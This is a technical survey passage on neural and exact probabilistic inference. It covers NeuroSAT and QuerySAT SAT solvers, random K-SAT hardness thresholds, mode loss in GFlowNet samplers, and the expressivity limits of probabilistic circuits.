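Finding one solution of a formula is usually much easier than computing such shares, though still NP-hard. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a graph neural network called NeuroSAT on an even simpler question, whether a formula has any solution.

A literal is a variable or its negation. NeuroSAT's graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. Links connect every clause to its literals and every literal to its negation. For (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), this gives six literal nodes and two clause nodes. Each round has two stages:

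1. Each clause node updates its 128 numbers using messages from its literals.
2. Each literal node updates its own 128 numbers using messages from its clauses and the current numbers of its negation.

After 26 rounds, the network computes one score for each literal and averages the scores to get its prediction.

The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs. A program added random clauses until a formula had no solution, then negated one literal in the last clause, which made it solvable again. The two formulas in a pair differed in one literal out of about a thousand, so statistics such as the number of clauses couldn't distinguish them. The only training target was one bit per formula, indicating whether it had a solution.

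NeuroSAT classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly. On a solvable formula, it typically predicted "no solution" with low confidence for several rounds, then abruptly switched to predicting "solvable" with high confidence and stopped changing. At that point, the literals' lists of numbers formed two clusters. Trying both ways of labeling one cluster true and the other false produced a solution for 70% of the solvable formulas, even though the training data contained no solutions.

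NeuroSAT's low confidence before the switch reflects uncertainty about whether a solution exists. It answered "no solution" on 96% of the unsolvable formulas and 27% of the solvable ones. Half of the formulas were solvable, so the chance that a formula it called unsolvable really was unsolvable was 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.27), or 78%. Running NeuroSAT for longer could reduce this uncertainty. Among solvable formulas with 200 variables, it solved fewer than 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in 104 rounds.

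The same architecture learned a different method when every unsolvable training formula contained one of three small contradictions. It reached 100% accuracy, apparently by memorizing the three patterns. This is a stored answer in the sense of the fourth premise. So the repeated updates that training produced depended on data without such a shortcut.

### A solver that checks its own proposals

*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues, 2021) introduces QuerySAT, which, unlike NeuroSAT, has a built-in way to test assignments. At each step, QuerySAT proposes a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for every variable, and a fixed formula scores each clause. For example, the clause (x1 or x2) scores 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2), which is 1 when either variable is true and 0.75 when both values are 0.5. The next step uses these scores and the direction in which changing the values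 would improve them. Training minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of the clause scores, so it requires no known solutions.

QuerySAT was trained with 32 steps on formulas with up to 100 variables. On formulas with up to 405 variables and three literals per clause, it solved 62% in 32 steps, 88% in 512 and 93% in 4,096. A network related to NeuroSAT, without the scoring mechanism, went from 28% to 58% over the same range. Looped language models gained little from running past their training range. But QuerySAT stops as soon as a proposal satisfies the formula, so extra steps can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A network estimating a posterior has no equally simple test for when to stop.

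### Where random formulas become hard

In random K-SAT, every clause has K literals, chosen at random. The difficulty depends mainly on α, the number of clauses per variable. With K = 3, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. A formula with 100 variables therefore has about 5 × 10^12 solutions on average with 300 clauses, and about 560,000 with 420. The number varies widely between formulas, and at 420 clauses some have a huge number of solutions while others have none.

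As α rises, large formulas pass through several regimes:

- At low α, solutions are plentiful and not yet divided into separate groups.
- Above the clustering threshold, the solutions split into a great many separate clusters. Within a cluster some variables can have the same value in every solution, and moving to another cluster requires changing many variables at once.
- Above the condensation threshold, a much smaller number of clusters contains most of the solutions.
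- Above the satisfiability threshold, there are almost never any solutions.

For 3-SAT, clustering and condensation both occur at 3.86 and satisfiability ends at 4.267. For 4-SAT, the three thresholds are 9.38, 9.547 and 9.931.

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, explain why belief propagation fails near the last threshold. Belief propagation assumes that a variable's neighbours are nearly independent once that variable is removed. This is reasonable in a large random formula, where loops tend to be long, but it stops being so when distant variables become correlated. Survey propagation, a variant from statistical physics, works better because it lets a variable be "undecided" as well as true or false.

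### How many rounds, and how far they reach

Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, used these regimes to test learned solvers. Their main test set contains 42,000 3-SAT formulas with α from 3 to 5, and 21,000 4-SAT formulas with α from 8 to 10. The number of variables, N, ranges from 16 to 256. They trained two versions of NeuroSAT on formulas of the same kinds, without using Selsam and colleagues' single-bit training signal. One version learned to reproduce solutions from a conventional solver, and the other minimized QuerySAT's loss. The second did much better, and all the scores below are for it.

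On 3-SAT, NeuroSAT performed equally well with 512 rounds and with 2N rounds, where N is the number of variables, and both did better than 32 rounds. Using 2N rounds takes less compute on smaller formulas, because it means 32 rounds for 16 variables and reaches 512 only at 256 variables. The extra rounds most likely help by resolving conflicts between clauses, and probably not by spreading information further. At α = 4, a variable shares clauses with about 24 others, so a message can reach almost every node in a 256-variable formula within a handful of rounds.

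For comparison, Skenderi and colleagues ran two classical methods. Focused Metropolis Search picks an unsatisfied clause at random and proposes flipping one of its variables. It accepts the flip if the number of unsatisfied clauses doesn't rise. On 3-SAT, it accepts a flip that raises the number by one with probability 0.37, and this probability is multiplied by 0.37 again for each further clause. Simulated annealing proposes flipping any variable and gradually lowers the probability of accepting flips that increase the number of unsatisfied clauses. The table gives the percentage of solvable formulas that each method solved, where a formula counts as solvable if at least one method found a solution.

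| Method | 3-SAT, N up to 256 | 4-SAT, N up to 256 | 3-SAT, N = 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, N = 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48 | 47.52 | 71.09 | 15.31 |
| QuerySAT | 92.38 | 66.57 | 89.56 | 59.98 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75 | 82.61 | 95.28 | 81.32 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98 | 95.15 | 99.76 | 98.60 |

NeuroSAT's score on 4-SAT fell by two thirds on the larger formulas, even though it ran more rounds as N grew. The focused search's score rose, but this may be partly because formulas that no method solves are not counted.

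The learned solvers were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134 seconds, while the focused search took less than 2 seconds on the same hardware.

Skenderi and colleagues then estimated each method's algorithmic threshold, the value of α below which it solves almost all very large formulas.

| Method | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
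| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 4.2 | 9.8 |

On 3-SAT, QuerySAT matched simulated annealing. On 4-SAT, both learned solvers failed below the clustering threshold of 9.38, where simple classical methods still succeed, so the intrinsic difficulty of the formulas can't explain these failures. One likely cause is that the networks trained only on formulas with up to 256 variables, while the threshold describes behaviour as the number of variables grows without limit. Learned iteration was weakest on the harder family of problems, but some of that weakness comes from the networks' training. Work on new designs has continued since this benchmark, for example in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026).

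Even a method that doesn't depend on training benefits from extra rounds only within a certain range. Skenderi and colleagues measured this for focused search on a related problem, colouring the nodes of a random graph with five colours so that no two linked nodes match. They counted one round as N attempted changes, where N is the number of nodes. With an average of 12.5 links per node, the typical number of rounds needed levelled off at about 3,200 however large the graph was, so a fixed number is enough. At 13 links, it grew almost in proportion to N, so it helps to allow more rounds for larger graphs. At 13.5 links, the fitted curve gives about 13 million rounds for 1,000 nodes and 3 × 10^18 for 10,000, so no practical number suffices for large graphs.

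### Search or relaxation

Selsam and colleagues concluded that neural networks "can learn to perform discrete search on their own". They pointed out that NeuroSAT predicts "solvable" with confidence only once it has a solution, and that it keeps finding solutions after hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, read off the network's assignment after every round of message passing. At first, many variables changed between rounds and the number of unsatisfied clauses dropped quickly. Later the changes became small, and the network usually settled on one assignment, sometimes getting stuck on a wrong one. This resembles greedy local search, except that the network changes many variables at once.

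Li and colleagues found no sign that the trained networks backtrack, as the strongest general-purpose solvers do. Those solvers assign variables one at a time, back up when they reach a contradiction, and record a new clause that rules out the same mistake. Adding the recorded clauses to a formula makes it easy for a backtracking solver, but networks trained on the original formulas failed to handle the expanded ones effectively.

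Hůla and colleagues interpret NeuroSAT differently, as performing a relaxation. A relaxation replaces each true-or-false variable with something continuous, here a vector, gradually adjusts all the vectors to increase a score for satisfied clauses, and then converts them back to true or false. They computed this score from NeuroSAT's internal numbers on formulas with two literals per clause and found that it rose over the rounds. Across different formulas, true literals also ended up in one region of the space and false literals in another.

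The falling number of unsatisfied clauses fits both accounts, because a continuous process that moves towards a consistent state would also produce improving assignments if someone rounded its vectors after every step. Neither study shows that NeuroSAT compares assignments, as search requires, and Hůla and colleagues say that the precise mechanism is still unknown.

Their experiments with restarts are evidence for relaxation. From a single random starting point, their simplified NeuroSAT solved 80% of solvable 40-variable formulas and 17.5% of Sudokus. With 32 starting points, it solved 89% of the formulas and 47% of the Sudokus. A run that compared many alternatives would probably depend less on where it started. Results improved further when ordinary code, rather than the network, fixed the variables the network seemed surest of and the network was run again on the simplified formula.

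QuerySAT fits the definition of search much better, since it proposes assignments, receives a score for every clause and uses the scores to make its next proposals. But the scoring is built in, so QuerySAT's success doesn't show that a network without it would learn to score assignments in training.

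## GFlowNet samplers on targets with many separated modes

A posterior sampler has to find every important group of solutions and return to each with the right frequency, whereas a satisfiability solver can stop at the first solution it finds. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for such tasks in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example a molecule from fragments, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called its reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the finished objects are samples from the posterior, and the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule doesn't have to be known in advance.

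### Trajectory balance with two outcomes

Suppose only two diagnoses, C and D, fit the evidence, and the prior times the likelihood is 0.06 for C and 0.04 for D. The total is 0.10, so the posterior probabilities are 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D.

A GFlowNet's forward policy gives the probability of each possible next step from a partly built object. Its backward policy works in reverse, giving the probability of each step that could have come last. It also learns a number Z, which estimates the total reward. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed training all three to satisfy one condition on every path from the empty object to a finished one:

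Z × forward probability of the path = reward of the object × backward probability of the path

The loss on a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides.

Only one path leads to each diagnosis here, so both backward probabilities are 1. The conditions are Z × P(C) = 0.06 and Z × P(D) = 0.04. Since P(C) and P(D) sum to one, adding the equations gives Z = 0.10, so P(C) = 0.6. Whitammer and colleagues prove in general that a GFlowNet with zero loss on every path samples objects exactly in proportion to their rewards.

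When several paths lead to the same object, the backward policy divides the object's reward among them so that the object isn't sampled too often. In the earlier clinic example, a sampler could reach the diagnosis "both diseases" by adding A and then B, or B and then A. A method that treated the two orders as separate objects would return this diagnosis 18.9% of the time instead of 10.5%.

### What one sample costs

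Each construction step takes one forward pass. In Whitammer and colleagues' experiments, a molecule took at most eight steps, with 100 to 2,000 choices at each. A string of 120 bits took 120 steps when the network added one bit at a time, and 12 when it added ten at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) compares the process to running a recurrent neural network that makes random choices.

The steps a GFlowNet takes to build an object add serial depth, as a written chain of thought does, but their number depends on the size of the object, not the difficulty of the query. A standard GFlowNet also can't undo an early choice. However, each sample is independent of the previous one, so there is no mixing time, the period MCMC needs before its samples represent the whole posterior.

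A GFlowNet's first step can be the hardest, because the right probability for a step depends on the total reward of everything that could follow it. For example, the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) has five solutions, and x1 is true in three of them. If every solution has the same reward and other assignments have almost none, a GFlowNet that chooses x1 first must make it true with probability close to 3/5. For long formulas, finding this probability amounts to counting solutions, which is #P-hard, and the network's later passes can't help because they run after the first choice is made.

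### How a sampler loses a mode

A mode is a region of high probability, and modes are separated when improbable objects lie between them. MCMC has trouble with separated modes because it usually has to cross the gap in small moves. A trained GFlowNet builds each object from scratch, so it has no gap to cross. During training, though, it has to find a mode before it can learn how much probability to assign to it.

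Now let C and D be two distant modes with the same masses as before, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the sampler trains only on objects it generates itself, and reaches D once in a million attempts and C otherwise. With Z = 0.06, which is 0.6 of the true total, trajectory balance holds almost exactly on every path to C. The loss on a path to D is about 180, but the sampler generates such paths so rarely that they add only 0.0002 to the average loss.

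Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved that this kind of training follows the gradient of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, up to a constant factor. The reverse divergence averages over the sampler's outputs, not over the true posterior. If the sampler always returns C, the divergence is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, even though the sampler misses 40% of the posterior. Averaging over the true posterior instead gives 4.9 nats if the sampler reaches D once in a million attempts, and grows without limit as the sampler reaches D less often. The exact posterior still minimizes the reverse divergence, but the sampler almost never generates the examples that would move it toward that posterior.

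Training on simulated patients avoids this problem. Among those with this evidence, 40% have D, so the log loss heavily penalizes a network that gives D almost no probability. A GFlowNet is useful when someone can score a proposed explanation but has no correct ones to train on.

Losing a mode also has the opposite effect to hedging, because this sampler in effect gives C a probability of nearly 1. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the training loss can appear to have converged while whole modes are missing. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) connects the expected loss to the error in the final distribution. But an expected loss depends on which paths it averages over, and *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) notes that in standard training those paths depend on the sampler's own policy.

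### Training on other paths

Trajectory balance has to hold on every path, so the training paths can come from anywhere. *Generative Flow Networks* explains that trajectory balance can train on paths from another source without reweighting them, while the reverse divergence requires reweighting, which usually makes the gradient very noisy. Most remedies for lost modes use this freedom to choose the training paths.

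The simplest approach is to flatten the sampler's probabilities (tempering) or mix in random actions. Bengio, Jain and colleagues' molecule sampler took a random action 5% of the time. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoid What You Know* why this can fail once a sampler has collapsed. Suppose reaching D takes 20 two-way choices, and the sampler strongly prefers the wrong option each time. With 5% random actions, it makes each right choice 2.5% of the time, and all 20 about once in 10^32 attempts. Choosing at random throughout would succeed about once in a million attempts.

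A second GFlowNet can be trained to explore for the first. In 2025, Minsu Kim and colleagues introduced adaptive teachers, a method that trains the second network to generate high-reward objects on which the first has a high loss. Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead train it to avoid objects that the first network already generates often enough given their reward. On a grid with separated modes, their method fitted the target faster than adaptive teachers did. In a search among about 10^13 short peptides for ones that a classifier rated likely to kill microbes, it found roughly ten times as many distinct candidates as the competing methods did.

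Other methods start from objects the sampler has already found. Replay trains on them again, while local search modifies them, for example by moving them up the gradient of the target with some added noise. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach to *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024). Local search helps most near known modes, since small changes rarely reach a distant one.

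Choi and colleagues tested two remedies on networks that turn noise into samples over a series of steps. Weighted replay repeats a stored sample more often if the target gives it more probability than the sampler does. The other remedy uses the partly trained network inside sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), then trains the network on the results. SMC moves a population of weighted samples through a series of intermediate distributions. The table gives the distance between the target and each method's samples, which the trained networks generated without SMC. Lower values are better.

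| Method | 40 peaks, 2 dimensions | 40 peaks, 5 dimensions | Many wells, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on its own samples | 607 | 3,110 | 29.6 |
| With weighted replay | 6.5 | 2,814 | 23.0 |
| With SMC exploration | 40 | 331 | 21.9 |
| With both | 6.5 | 83 | 23.0 |
| SMC without a trained network | 41 | 1,788 | 29.1 |

On both targets with 40 peaks, the network trained on its own samples did much worse than SMC, an ordinary algorithm that involves no training, but with both remedies it did much better. When the methods could also use the target's gradient, the network with both remedies did not always beat SMC. It scored 3,579 on a 50-dimensional target with 40 peaks, compared with 37,836 for SMC. On another 50-dimensional target it scored 2,018, while an adaptive form of SMC had scored 1,477 in an earlier paper.

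These distances measure the quality of the samples, not the computation needed to produce them. Training takes computation that plain SMC doesn't need, so a lower distance doesn't mean the network needs less computation to draw a few samples from one target. Bengio, Jain and colleagues' 2021 comparison with MCMC did match the number of molecules scored. Within a limit of a million, their GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with high rewards, and the MCMC method found fewer than 100.

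A network can also find modes that no training sample has reached, if the modes follow a pattern. In several of these experiments, the modes lie near the corners of a grid, so learning about some corners can help a network guess the others. The secret input to a one-way function follows no such pattern.

### Dividing the modes among several samplers

Younis and colleagues train many GFlowNets at once and use a small classifier to divide each object's reward among them. If the classifier assigns C to one sampler and D to another, then Z = 0.06 is correct for the first and Z = 0.04 for the second. Choosing between the samplers in proportion to Z restores the 60/40 split, but one of them still has to reach D. On a test with a few tiny, distant modes, adding samplers didn't help.

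They also tested the method on a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optimal genotypes. Each method had 64 samplers that together could generate 262 million objects. Samplers that divided the reward and exchanged their discoveries found 39% of the optima, compared with 31% for independent samplers and 20% for 64 copies that trained as a single sampler.

The experiment did not compare the samplers with MCMC or SMC, and exhaustive search would solve the task much more simply. A genotype consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are only 1,048,576 genotypes. Trying each one once would find all 1,024 optima using 0.4% of the budget. The samplers therefore missed modes because they concentrate on what they have already found, not because the target is intrinsically difficult.

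### Posteriors inside language models

A language model generates text from left to right, but many useful queries condition on text that comes later, such as inferring the middle sentence of a story from its first and last sentences. The model can easily score any proposed middle sentence by computing the probability of the whole story, but sampling middle sentences in proportion to that probability is a posterior query. In 2023, Edward Hu and colleagues trained language models with GFlowNet objectives to answer such queries.

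Later work has found mode loss here too. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained this way often begin different answers with nearly identical text, and favour answers that are too short or too long. It attributes this partly to replay, which is meant to prevent mode loss but can confine training to a tiny part of the space, depending on which samples are stored. It proposes adding a training signal at intermediate points in the text and replaying a more varied set of examples. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) instead develops a family of losses for tuning language models on their own samples and on samples from elsewhere.

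### What remains to be done for each query

Bengio, Jain and colleagues wrote that training a GFlowNet "amortizes the cost of search during training". This is a fair description for a single fixed target. Training generates objects, scores them and uses the scores to generate better ones, which is a form of search. The finished sampler builds one object at a time and needs no further evaluations of the target, which *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes is true of neural samplers in general. A forward pass could still involve some search, but the method doesn't require it.

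A GFlowNet saves computation when it draws many samples from the same target, but a new patient with different symptoms is a new target. Training a new GFlowNet for each patient would mean searching again each time, with much more computation than a single MCMC run might need. The alternative is amortized inference across patients, with the symptoms as an input. Bengio and Hu favour this approach, using a separate model of the world to generate as many practice queries as the available computation allows. But the network must produce the right first-step probabilities for a target it has never seen, so it faces the same limits as any other amortized predictor.

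Some methods compromise by keeping some iteration at run time. In *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026) train a sampler on a family of targets, and the sampler then adjusts its proposals to the specific target as it runs. On targets from that family, it outperformed both samplers trained for a single target and adaptive methods without training.

Scientist AI may fit the fixed-target case better than a diagnostic system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that GFlowNet objectives could be used to sample and weight Scientist AI's candidate theories of the world. The posterior over theories changes only when new data arrive, so one sampler could serve many questions. A mode missed by the sampler would affect all of them. If the missing theories held 40% of the posterior and were the only ones that predicted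 harm from some action, the system would estimate the probability of harm as near zero. Drawing more theories from the same sampler would not correct that estimate.

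## Probabilistic circuits that answer exactly in one pass

GFlowNets and the other networks described so far approximate the posterior of a model not designed to be easy to query. Probabilistic circuits instead restrict the model so that certain kinds of query are always easy. According to *Einsum Networks* (2020), the earliest probabilistic circuits were the arithmetic circuits of the early 2000s. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) brought the many later variants into one framework.

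### Sums, products and simple inputs

A probabilistic circuit is a network with three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A product node multiplies its inputs, which treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, which makes a mixture of their distributions. Given a value for every variable, the top node outputs the probability of that combination.

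Suppose a mixture has two parts with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and A and B are independent within each part. In the first part, A is true with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. In the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that both are true is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23.

To find the probability of A alone, we sum over both values of B. Within each part, B's two probabilities add up to 1, so the circuit can put 1 in place of B's input. This gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The probability of B given A is then 0.23 / 0.41, or about 0.56, compared with 0.31 without the evidence. A and B are independent within each part, but seeing A raises the weight of the first part, where B is common, from 0.3 to 0.66.

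The same method works for large circuits. Ignoring 60 of 100 yes-or-no variables would ordinarily require summing over 2^60 combinations. A circuit needs only one run, with the inputs for those 60 variables set to 1.

### Three structural properties

The trick works only if the circuit has the right structure. A node's scope is the set of variables it depends on.

- A circuit is smooth if the nodes feeding each sum all have the same scope.
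- It is decomposable if the nodes feeding each product have no variables in common.
- It is deterministic if, for any complete assignment of values, at most one of the nodes feeding each sum is above zero.

Decomposability, which requires the factors of a product to share no variables, matters most. It ensures that the sum of the product equals the product of the sums. Without it, a circuit could multiply "A is true" by "A is false". That product is zero for either value of A, so it should sum to zero, but summing each factor separately gives 1 × 1 = 1. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, calls smoothness somewhat cosmetic, because a circuit that isn't smooth either can be made smooth or doesn't represent a valid distribution.

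| Query | Properties needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of some values, ignoring the other variables | Smooth and decomposable | One run |
| Probability of some values given others | Smooth and decomposable | Two runs and a division |
| Most probable complete assignment | Decomposable and deterministic | One run, with each sum replaced by a maximum |

Each run takes time proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. The last query needs determinism because taking the maximum over the parts of a mixture doesn't add up the probabilities of parts that produce the same outcome. If three parts have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first always produces x while the other two always produce y, taking the maximum gives x, although y has probability 0.6.

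### What the guarantee covers

Apart from rounding errors, these answers are exact for the distribution the circuit represents, but they are only as accurate about the world as that distribution is. Peharz describes the case where the distribution is inaccurate as "garbage in, garbage out".

The circuit performs the same arithmetic whatever the evidence, so a rare or confusing case takes no more steps than an ordinary one. It doesn't propose explanations and test them. Finding the most probable assignment does involve comparing scored alternatives, but the set of comparisons is fixed, and the designer can list them in advance.

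A circuit that answers in one pass can still be deep. For the shuffled cards, a circuit can have one node for each of the 60 orders after each move, with 60 products feeding each node. It then tracks the cards exactly through a thousand moves using 3.6 million products. This is consistent with the limits on constant-depth circuits because the depth grows with the number of moves, and the designer has to provide that serial depth when building the circuit. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) shows that circuits over n variables gain from each extra layer, but that the benefit greatly diminishes once the depth reaches the order of (log n)².

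### Where the hardness went

To build a circuit for the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the designer also has to count its solutions to set the weights. Multiplying the two clauses breaks decomposability because both contain x2, so we split on x2 instead. One part has x2 true and leaves x1 and x3 as fair coins. It covers four of the five solutions, so it gets weight 4/5. The other part has x2 false and both x1 and x3 true, and gets weight 1/5. This circuit has all three properties and answers any query about the solutions in a pass or two.

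For a general formula this preparation is intractable, and it remains so even if the circuit only has to be approximate. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. As in the earlier construction for approximate answers, they add a variable to a formula so that the variable's probability shows whether the formula has a solution. Any model within 1/4 of the resulting distribution gives the variable a probability close enough to show this too. Constructing such a model is therefore NP-hard if the model can compute marginals efficiently, whether or not it is a circuit.

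Some distributions have no small smooth, decomposable circuit even though their queries are easy to answer. Martens and Medabalimi consider m towns, any two of which can be linked. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every town without forming a loop, and there are m^(m−2) of them. If each tree is equally likely, a fast algorithm based on determinants can compute the probability of any combination of links. Yet every smooth, decomposable circuit for this distribution needs more than 2^(m/30240) nodes. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, and it refuted an earlier suggestion that every distribution with easy marginals might have a small circuit.

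Their proof writes a circuit with s nodes as a sum of at most s² terms. Each term is the product of two functions that depend on separate sets of links, with at least a third of the links in each set. Since no term can be negative, a positive value in one term can't be canceled by another, so every term must be zero on every set of links that isn't a tree. Many triangles of towns have two links in one set and the third in the other. Neither function depends on all three links, so to be zero whenever all three are present, the term must be zero either on every tree with the first two links or on every tree with the third. There are so many such triangles that each term can be positive on only an exponentially small share of the trees.

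The constant in the exponent makes this bound too weak to be useful for circuits of ordinary size, such as one for a hundred towns. The bound exceeds the number of possible links only above about 1.2 million towns. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve it substantially.

Requiring determinism can also make a circuit much larger. Leland and Choi describe distributions over an n × n grid of bits that have decomposable circuits of size proportional to n². Any circuit for them that is also deterministic must have size exponential in n, even if it only approximates the target to within about 1/16. A designer who wants the most probable assignment as well as marginals may therefore need a far larger circuit.

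### Subtraction and squaring

The determinant that counts spanning trees depends on cancellation, which circuits with only nonnegative weights can't use. In *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, de Colnet and Mengel (2021) note that allowing subtraction can make circuits exponentially smaller, but prove that it gives no such advantage to deterministic circuits. *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* (2026) constructs polynomials that have small circuits with subtraction. Without subtraction, any circuit that computes such a polynomial, or even just some power of it, is exponentially large.

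A circuit that uses subtraction might output a negative probability. Squaring the output prevents this. For example, let A and B be 0 or 1, and let the circuit compute A − B. The square is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. To turn these squares into probabilities, we divide them by their total over all four assignments. Expanding the square gives A² − 2AB + B², and the three terms sum to 2, −2 and 2 over those assignments. The total is 2, so each of the two unequal assignments has probability 1/2.

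Expanding a square multiplies every part of a mixture by every other part, so the time for exact sums grows with the square of the circuit's size, as in the squared circuits of *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (2023). The expansion also requires structured decomposability, meaning that products with the same scope all divide their variables in the same way. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) proves that some functions with small ordinary circuits need exponentially large squared ones.

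Another extension, from *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* by Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck, encodes probabilities as the coefficients of a polynomial. It can represent everything that ordinary circuits can at a similar size, and also determinantal point processes, which include the uniform distribution over spanning trees. The spanning-tree result therefore limits only one kind of circuit, and exact inference in one pass is possible beyond that limit.

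### How well circuits predict text and images

Even when a small, accurate circuit exists, training may not find it. Expectation–maximization, a common method, alternates between inferring which parts of the mixtures produced the data and re-estimating the weights, but it can settle on a poor solution. Choosing the circuit's structure is another problem, which *SymCircuit* (2026) addresses with reinforcement learning.

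Much of the progress has come from making circuits fit graphics processors. Designers now group nodes into blocks that a processor can evaluate as matrix operations. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) makes these matrices sparse in a regular pattern. Its text model is a hidden Markov model, a kind of circuit. With h hidden states, an ordinary version takes h² operations per character and the sparse version takes 2h^1.5. At 262,144 states, this is 256 times less arithmetic, and the memory needed for training falls from 288 to 65 gigabytes. The sparse version could use up to 524,288 states, compared with 32,768 for the ordinary version.

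The table compares their results with an earlier circuit and a neural diffusion model. Lower values are better in every row, and the diffusion models' text scores are upper bounds.

| Data | Earlier circuit | Zhang and colleagues' circuit | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 321 | 190 | 40 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, bits per colour value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
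| ImageNet at 64 × 64, bits per colour value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

The circuit comes fairly close to the neural models in the table on single characters. On word pieces, its perplexity is 190 instead of 40, which means an extra log loss of about 2.2 bits per token. Those neural models are well behind current language models. The image circuits modelled each 8 × 8 patch separately, so they couldn't use dependence between patches. Circuits are fast, though, and generating 256 characters took 0.017 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for an older diffusion model that scored slightly worse.

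The initial weights also affected the results. With 32,768 states, one version reached 1.88 bits per character when trained from random weights and 1.81 when Zhang and colleagues built its initial weights from three smaller trained circuits. Inference is exact in both circuits, so the whole difference comes from how well they fit the data.

### Why language is difficult for them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, trace the gap between circuits and transformers to two causes. The first is that a circuit predicts the next token by averaging a limited set of distributions, and the average can't give a token more probability than the highest that any of those distributions gives it. Each hidden state can give more than half of its probability to only one token, so a hidden Markov model with 128 states and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can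 give a probability above one half to at most 128 different tokens, whatever the context.

A transformer avoids this by adding up scores for each token and converting them to probabilities at the end. When Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it did about as well as a two-layer transformer on a small news dataset. On a larger Wikipedia dataset, the change improved the model, but it still did worse than the transformer.

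The second cause is that a transformer can vary which words it relates to each other depending on the text, whereas most large circuits combine variables in an order the designer fixes in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences in which tokens depended either on close neighbours or on distant ones. The circuits' loss was 3.14 to 3.16 nats per token with a suitable order, near the transformer's 3.02, but about 6.3 with the wrong order.

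Combining circuits with different orders under one sum node helps in principle and keeps marginals exact. It lowered the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of the two kinds of sequence, but made no difference on the news text. Zhao and colleagues prove that circuits free to mix orders can be much smaller than circuits with one fixed order, but say that training them effectively is still an open problem.

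### Combining circuits with neural networks

Whether a hybrid keeps the guarantee depends on where the neural network is placed. If it replaces the circuit's output layer, as in Zhao and colleagues' modified model, predictions improve, but the model is no longer built from sums and products of the required kind. It can still predict the next token, but it can no longer efficiently compute exact answers to questions that skip over unknown tokens.

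The network can instead take the evidence as input and set the weights of a circuit over the unknowns. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses circuits this way to let a language model predict several bytes at once. All queries about those bytes can be computed exactly under the distribution these weights define. But the network sets the weights in an ordinary forward pass, so the distribution can still have all the errors of amortized inference. The circuit also can't handle queries in which part of the network's input is missing, because that input is not among its variables.

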